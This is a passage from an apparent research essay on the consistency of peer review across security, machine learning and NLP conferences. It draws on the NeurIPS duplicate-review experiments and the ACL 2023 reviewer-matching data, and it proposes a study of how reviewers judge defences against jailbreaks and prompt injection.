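| Olszewski and colleagues | Accepted security papers that used machine learning, 2013–2022 | Code that they could find | 40% |
| Apruzzese and colleagues | Accepted security papers on attacks and defences for machine learning, 2019–2021 | Public source code | 50% |
| Hicsonmez and colleagues | Accepted machine learning and vision papers, 2021–2025 | Public code for training or testing | About 40–50% |
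| Magnusson and colleagues | All NLP submissions with a checklist response | Authors' claims that they would share code | 46% |

The figures for the three fields are not directly comparable, so they don't show that the fields are equally open. The NLP figure includes rejected papers and relies on authors' self-reports. The machine learning figure covers every subject at those conferences, including theory, while the security figures cover only selected topics. Even the two security audits differ by ten percentage points at the same four conferences, because they cover different years and kinds of paper.

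Comparisons of whether code runs are even less reliable. Olszewski and colleagues allowed an hour to repair each artifact, while participants in the ICML project could spend as long as they liked and publish several attempts. The security code was also much older on average. The fields can't be compared on whether papers' numbers support their claims, because no audit in machine learning or NLP uses the same definitions as the two security audits of pitfalls.

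A fair comparison would need to start with one kind of claim, such as that a defence stops jailbreaks or prompt injection. Researchers could draw random samples of papers from the same years and hide the venues and author names from the assessors. The assessors would use the same definitions to record each paper's threat model, its strongest attack and whether the attack's designers had adapted it to the defence.

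Auditors would then run each paper's code with the same time limit and have one team attack every defence with the same budget. Papers without code should stay in the sample, because excluding them would make a venue look better if only its most careful authors shared code. When code is missing, the team could try to rebuild the defence from the paper's description, as Raff did.

Such a study would be large but feasible. Researchers would need about 93 papers from each community to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level. Olszewski and colleagues spent an estimated eight person-years on their audit. Coding agents could now save much of that time, though people would still have to check the agents' work.

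The researchers should also record where each author usually publishes and include people who publish in more than one community. Otherwise, a large gap between venues might only reflect who submits to each. Even then, they couldn't tell from accepted papers whether reviewers had demanded the stronger tests or authors had run them without being asked.

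## Experiments and surveys on reviewers

Having two groups judge the same paper is the most direct way to find out what other reviewers would have decided, which an audit of published papers can't show. NeurIPS ran this experiment in 2014 and 2021, and both times one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014, the NeurIPS programme chairs picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report the results in full in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. NeurIPS repeated the experiment with more papers in 2021 (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). That time the committees didn't know they were in an experiment.

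| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected disagreement if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

In 2021, each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers, so two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of them. The real committees disagreed less often, but not by a large margin.

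The 2021 result also counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 26.6%.

Both copies of a paper went through the same conference, with the same rules and review form, so the disagreement is a baseline for how much decisions vary when neither the venue nor the label changes. If a jailbreak defence is rejected under one label and accepted the next year under another, that is almost no evidence about the effect of the labels, because a second committee could easily have reversed the first decision under the same label. Researchers could still detect an effect of area, but they would need hundreds of papers for the chance differences to average out.

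Chance explains only part of the baseline, though. Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts: the quality all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed harshness, personal opinion accounted for about half of the remaining variation. They note that such opinions may reflect different expertise. If one committee includes someone whose job is breaking defences, some of the apparent noise comes from who reviewed the paper.

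After the 2021 conference, area chairs and senior area chairs commented on 99 of the disputed papers. In 48% of their answers, they said the paper was borderline. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method. A missing adaptive attack would be such a problem.

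Ethics flags suggest that reviewers are unreliable at noticing a particular problem. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The expected overlap by chance was less than one paper. Reviewers might be more consistent in requesting adaptive attacks, but nobody has measured that consistency.

The 2021 experiment probably overstates disagreement slightly, because some authors put more effort into answering the committee that seemed more favourable. For 50 papers, they replied only to the committee that had given higher scores. The 882 papers also covered all of machine learning, so probably few of them were about attacks and defences.

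Two committees can agree on a decision and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that they would agree perfectly if both chose papers by counting references. Similarly, two committees that had never heard of adaptive attacks might both accept a defence that doesn't work.

### Matching reviewers to NLP papers

The NLP community has better data on what happens when a paper reaches the wrong reviewer. In *What Factors Should Paper-Reviewer Assignments Rely On?*, Jakobsen and Rogers (2022) surveyed authors, reviewers and area chairs. They found that 54% of the reviewers had received papers in the right area but on subjects that didn't interest them.

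For ACL 2023, the organisers tried to match reviewers to papers by area, type of contribution (such as a new dataset or a reproduction study) and language studied. Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues analysed the resulting 12,606 reviews in *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (2023). About 83% of the reviews came from reviewers who matched the paper's area, and about 85% from reviewers who matched its contribution type.

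Matching reviewers to papers by area made the reviewers more confident but hardly changed the spread of their soundness scores. Among matched reviewers, 66% rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 52% of the others. The two groups may still have noticed different flaws, since two reviewers can give a defence the same score for completely different reasons.

Reviewers' confidence can also be misleading. For papers on languages other than English, reviewers who didn't know the language were about five percentage points more likely to report high confidence than those who did. A reviewer who has never attacked a defence could be just as unaware of what they are missing.

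ACL also let authors report problems with the reviews they received, and they reported 12.9% of reviews. The most common complaint, about 5.4% of all reviews, was that the reviewer had relied on shortcuts such as "not novel" or "too simple". Authors said that 4.3% of reviews showed a lack of expertise, and that 1.2% didn't suit the type of contribution. Once Rogers and colleagues accounted for scores and other factors, neither a match by area nor a match by contribution made a significant difference to the number of complaints.

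Complaints are a poor measure of bad reviewing, however. About 95% of them concerned reviews with at least one score of 3 or below, and reviewers who participated more actively received more complaints. Authors may well complain about a reviewer who correctly insists on an adaptive attack. The organisers also didn't assign mismatched reviewers at random, so the papers those reviewers received may have differed from the rest.

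ACL 2023 replaced its overall score with separate scores for soundness and excitement, in the hope that more specific questions would produce more consistent answers. For accepted papers, reviewers agreed 77% of the time on whether the work was sound and only 37% of the time on whether it was exciting. Rogers and colleagues took this as a sign that specific questions help.

That conclusion looks too generous. Reviewers considered nearly all the accepted papers sound, so they would have agreed often even by chance. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), agreement across all papers was 0.22 for soundness and 0.23 for excitement. Asking about soundness separately may still focus the discussion, but it doesn't seem to have made reviewers judge it more consistently.

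### What security reviewers say they look for

In *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system* (IEEE S&P 2022), Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 21 reviewers from the leading security conferences. They listed 313 people who had served on at least two programme committees between 2015 and 2019, and invited 70 of them, chosen at random.

When the team asked the 21 reviewers how they evaluate papers, 19 mentioned novelty, only nine mentioned correctness, and seven mentioned whether the evaluation was complete. The other twelve may have left out correctness because they take it for granted. Still, the answers don't support the idea that security reviewers think mainly about whether a claim would survive an attack.

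The reviewers were much more specific about reasons to reject a paper. They named 52 "red flags", including a missing attack model, poor experiments, and tests under conditions that favour the authors' method. A missing adaptive attack wasn't among them. That may be because only two of the reviewers listed machine learning or AI security among their research interests.

Some of the answers suggest that a paper could suffer if its reviewers work in other areas. Four reviewers said they do their best with a high-level review of such a paper. Two others thought it almost certainly didn't fit the conference, and reviewers often reject these papers with advice to submit elsewhere. An unusual safety paper could therefore be rejected, however good its evidence, because nobody on the committee works on its subject.

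Six reviewers complained about randomness in decisions on papers that reviewers neither all liked nor all disliked. One described authors who resubmit almost unchanged papers until they get lucky, and didn't blame them. The complaints fit the NeurIPS results, although no leading security conference appears to have published a similar experiment.

The interviews can't show that security reviewers differ from reviewers in machine learning or NLP, because the team didn't ask those reviewers the same questions. The interviews also took place between November 2019 and March 2020, before the papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection that now take up much of these conferences' time.

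Reviewers from outside security aren't necessarily more lenient. A post on the blog Computer Architecture Today criticises hardware reviewers who see no point in publishing a defence with any weakness, and argues that a defence only needs to make attacks harder than the best existing defence does. A reviewer who objects to any weakness might reject StruQ because its paper reports a weakness to one attack, but accept a rival whose inventors never tested it against that attack.

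### Learning from deliberately random assignments

Some conferences assign reviewers partly at random, so that dishonest reviewers can't arrange to judge their friends' papers. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, used this randomness to estimate what would have happened under other assignment rules.

The method gives each review a weight:

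weight = probability of that assignment under the new rule / probability under the rule in use

If a reviewer had a 50% chance of getting a paper under the old rule and would certainly get it under the new one, the review counts twice. If the new rule would never have made the assignment, the review gets zero weight. The weighted average estimates how the new rule would have performed, without running it.

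The method cannot weight an assignment that had no chance of happening under the old rule. For these cases, Saveski and colleagues calculated a range of possible results under different assumptions. One assumption was that a reviewer who matches a paper better on every available signal is at least as expert. This held for about 76% of the pairs of assignments where they could check it at AAAI 2022.

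At that conference, software had assigned 8,450 papers to 3,145 senior reviewers. It combined the reviewers' bids with a score for fit, based on how closely the paper's text resembled the reviewer's earlier work and how well their chosen subject areas matched. Text had three-quarters of the weight in that score. Saveski and colleagues estimated that reviewers would have been less expert if text had a quarter of the weight or less and subject areas had the rest. It was unclear whether giving text even more weight would have helped.

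They also studied a small privacy workshop with 95 papers and 35 reviewers, where relying more on text and less on bids appeared to give papers reviewers with more expertise. This gives some reason to doubt the respondents to Jakobsen and Rogers's survey, who generally ranked automatic similarity scores as the least important factor in matching. But they may have cared more about getting an interested reviewer than an expert one.

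Saveski and colleagues measured what they call review quality by reviewers' own ratings of their expertise and confidence. Nobody checked whether the reviews found more mistakes or led to better decisions. ACL 2023's experience with languages is a reason not to treat these ratings as equivalent to review quality. The study is decent evidence that subject labels alone are a poor way to find reviewers who consider themselves experts, but it doesn't show that those reviewers would ask for stronger attacks.

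### Scores and acceptance by subject area

ICLR's public records should make it easy to compare subject areas. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* lists each paper's area, rating and confidence. The Hugging Face dataset *ICLR 2026* includes the ratings, confidence scores and text of individual reviews. But there doesn't seem to be a published summary by primary area for 2025 or 2026. The closest is the study by Xu and colleagues, who grouped papers by content rather than by the label their authors chose.

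Such a summary would need care because the acceptance rate depends on which papers it includes. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers in 2026, which is 27% of the 19,525 valid submissions but 39% of those that received a decision. The rates differ mostly because authors withdrew 5,042 papers. If authors in one area withdraw more readily after bad reviews, that area will look stricter when the rate includes withdrawn papers and more lenient when it excludes them.

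Scores from different years aren't comparable either. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR statistics*, the average score was 5.12 in 2025 and 4.21 in 2026, and the average for accepted papers fell from 6.43 to 5.39. The papers probably didn't get that much worse in a year, and part of the fall may be due to the score reset after the identity leak. Combining both years would make any area that grew quickly in 2026 look weak.

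ACL 2023 did publish its acceptance rates by track. These are the rates for papers submitted directly to the conference, in tracks that might plausibly receive safety papers:

| Track | Papers | Main conference | Findings | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and NLP | 54 | 22% | 31% | 54% |
| Interpretability and Analysis of Models | 189 | 24% | 28% | 52% |
| Large Language Models | 252 | 28% | 21% | 49% |
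| Machine Learning for NLP | 313 | 21% | 23% | 44% |
| NLP Applications | 354 | 23% | 20% | 43% |
| Computational Social Science | 113 | 22% | 19% | 42% |
| Dialogue and Interactive Systems | 269 | 25% | 15% | 40% |

These figures do not establish that ethics reviewers are easier to please than dialogue reviewers. With only 54 papers, the ethics figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Authors also choose their tracks, so one track may receive better papers.

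Similar rates don't prove that standards are the same, either. ACL gave its senior area chairs a target of about 22% for the main conference, which is probably why the rates in that column are so close. A track with demanding reviewers and one with lenient reviewers would both end up near the target.

A more useful comparison is between papers of the same type inside and outside their own track. Interpretability papers had an acceptance rate of 52.7% in the interpretability track and 51.6% elsewhere. For papers that contributed data or other resources, the rates were 48.4% in their own track and 49.5% elsewhere. These small differences suggest that the track label mattered little for acceptance, although authors might have sent different kinds of interpretability paper to different tracks. The figures also don't show whether reviewers in different tracks asked for the same experiments.

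Reproduction studies were accepted surprisingly often (66%, compared with 47% overall). That is encouraging for people who re-test other researchers' defences, but there were only about 80 of these studies, and their authors may have been unusually careful.

### When the same word means different things

Outside computer science, sociologists have directly studied how disciplines define good work. For *How Professors Think* (2009), Michèle Lamont studied twelve panels that awarded fellowships and grants in the social sciences and humanities in the United States. She drew on 81 interviews with panellists and programme officers, and observed three of the panels.

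Lamont and her colleagues found that academics in different fields praised originality but meant different things by it. When social scientists referred to originality, they meant new methods 27% of the time, compared with 4% for humanities scholars. Historians and humanities scholars were much more likely to praise a new approach to a subject, such as a fresh way of reading a familiar author.

Something similar could easily happen with safety papers. Security and machine learning conferences both value novelty, but a security reviewer might look for a new attack, while a machine learning reviewer might look for a new training method. If reviewers can interpret "novelty" differently, they can also disagree about what counts as a "thorough evaluation", even when they answer the same question on their review forms.

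The panellists usually agreed despite these differences, partly by deferring to whoever knew the subject best. A later comparison with panels in Finland found less deference when several members had the same expertise. A single specialist in attacks might therefore have a lot of influence on a mixed committee, provided the others recognised that the question was about attacks.

The comparison is limited because Lamont's panels judged proposals, not completed research. A historian and an economist also have less in common than two computer scientists who both work on language models and may share co-authors.

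### An experiment that would answer the question

To separate the effects of labels and reviewers, researchers could send the same safety papers to reviewers from security, machine learning and NLP. They might start with 180 unpublished papers, used with their authors' consent, that each propose a defence against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Three reviewers from each community would judge every paper. All nine would use the same form, so that differences between venues' rules couldn't affect the result.

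Within each community, the organisers would choose the reviewers and then toss a coin to decide whether each reviewer saw the paper under "security" or "societal considerations". Because the label would not affect who received the paper, any difference between the two groups would come from how reviewers read the label. In a second round, the software could use the label to choose the reviewers, which would show how much the label affects who is matched to the paper.

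Each community should also have two separate groups of reviewers judge some of the papers under the same label. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't tell disagreement between security and NLP reviewers from the ordinary disagreement that NeurIPS found within a single conference.

People who don't know which community a reviewer belongs to would record whether the reviewer objected to the threat model, asked for an adaptive attack, or noticed one already in the appendix. These records would matter more than the scores because two communities might accept the same number of papers for very different reasons.

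One team would then attack every defence, including the rejected ones, with the same budget for each. If security reviewers asked for twice as many experiments but accepted just as many defences that later broke, they would be more demanding without being better judges. Testing the rejected defences would also show whether strict reviewers had rejected some that worked.

If two communities disagreed on 23% of papers, as the NeurIPS committees did in 2021, a study would need 180 papers for about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points in their acceptance rates, and about 720 papers to detect a difference of five points. Detecting an effect of the label would take even more papers, because each group of reviewers would see only one label.

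Judging 180 papers once in each community would take 1,620 reviews, and judging a third of them a second time would add 540. The total of 2,160 is well below the 3,629 reviews that the NDSS committee wrote in 2025, so the experiment would take a lot of work but would not be unreasonable. The attacks might well take more work than the reviews.

Earlier studies suggest some precautions. At ACL 2023, reviewers recognised 306 of the 628 submissions whose authors had disclosed a public preprint, so papers in the experiment should stay private until it ends. Authors should write one reply for all the reviewers, so that no author can focus on the friendliest group. Because the communities overlap, the organisers would also have to record where each reviewer usually publishes and reviews.

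Nobody seems to have run an experiment like this. The NeurIPS experiments come closest, but they drew both committees from one community, didn't vary the papers' subject-area labels and didn't re-test the papers' claims. Saveski and colleagues had random assignment, but their only outcome was how reviewers rated themselves.

A single conference could run a cheaper version with its normal submissions. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (2023) describes a way to make reviewer assignments more random with little loss of quality. If ICLR used it, researchers could compare how often reviewers who have and haven't published attacks asked for an adaptive attack on similar defences. The reviews are public, but researchers would need ICLR's help to find out which anonymous reviewers had published attacks. The comparison would still exclude security researchers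 who never review for ICLR.
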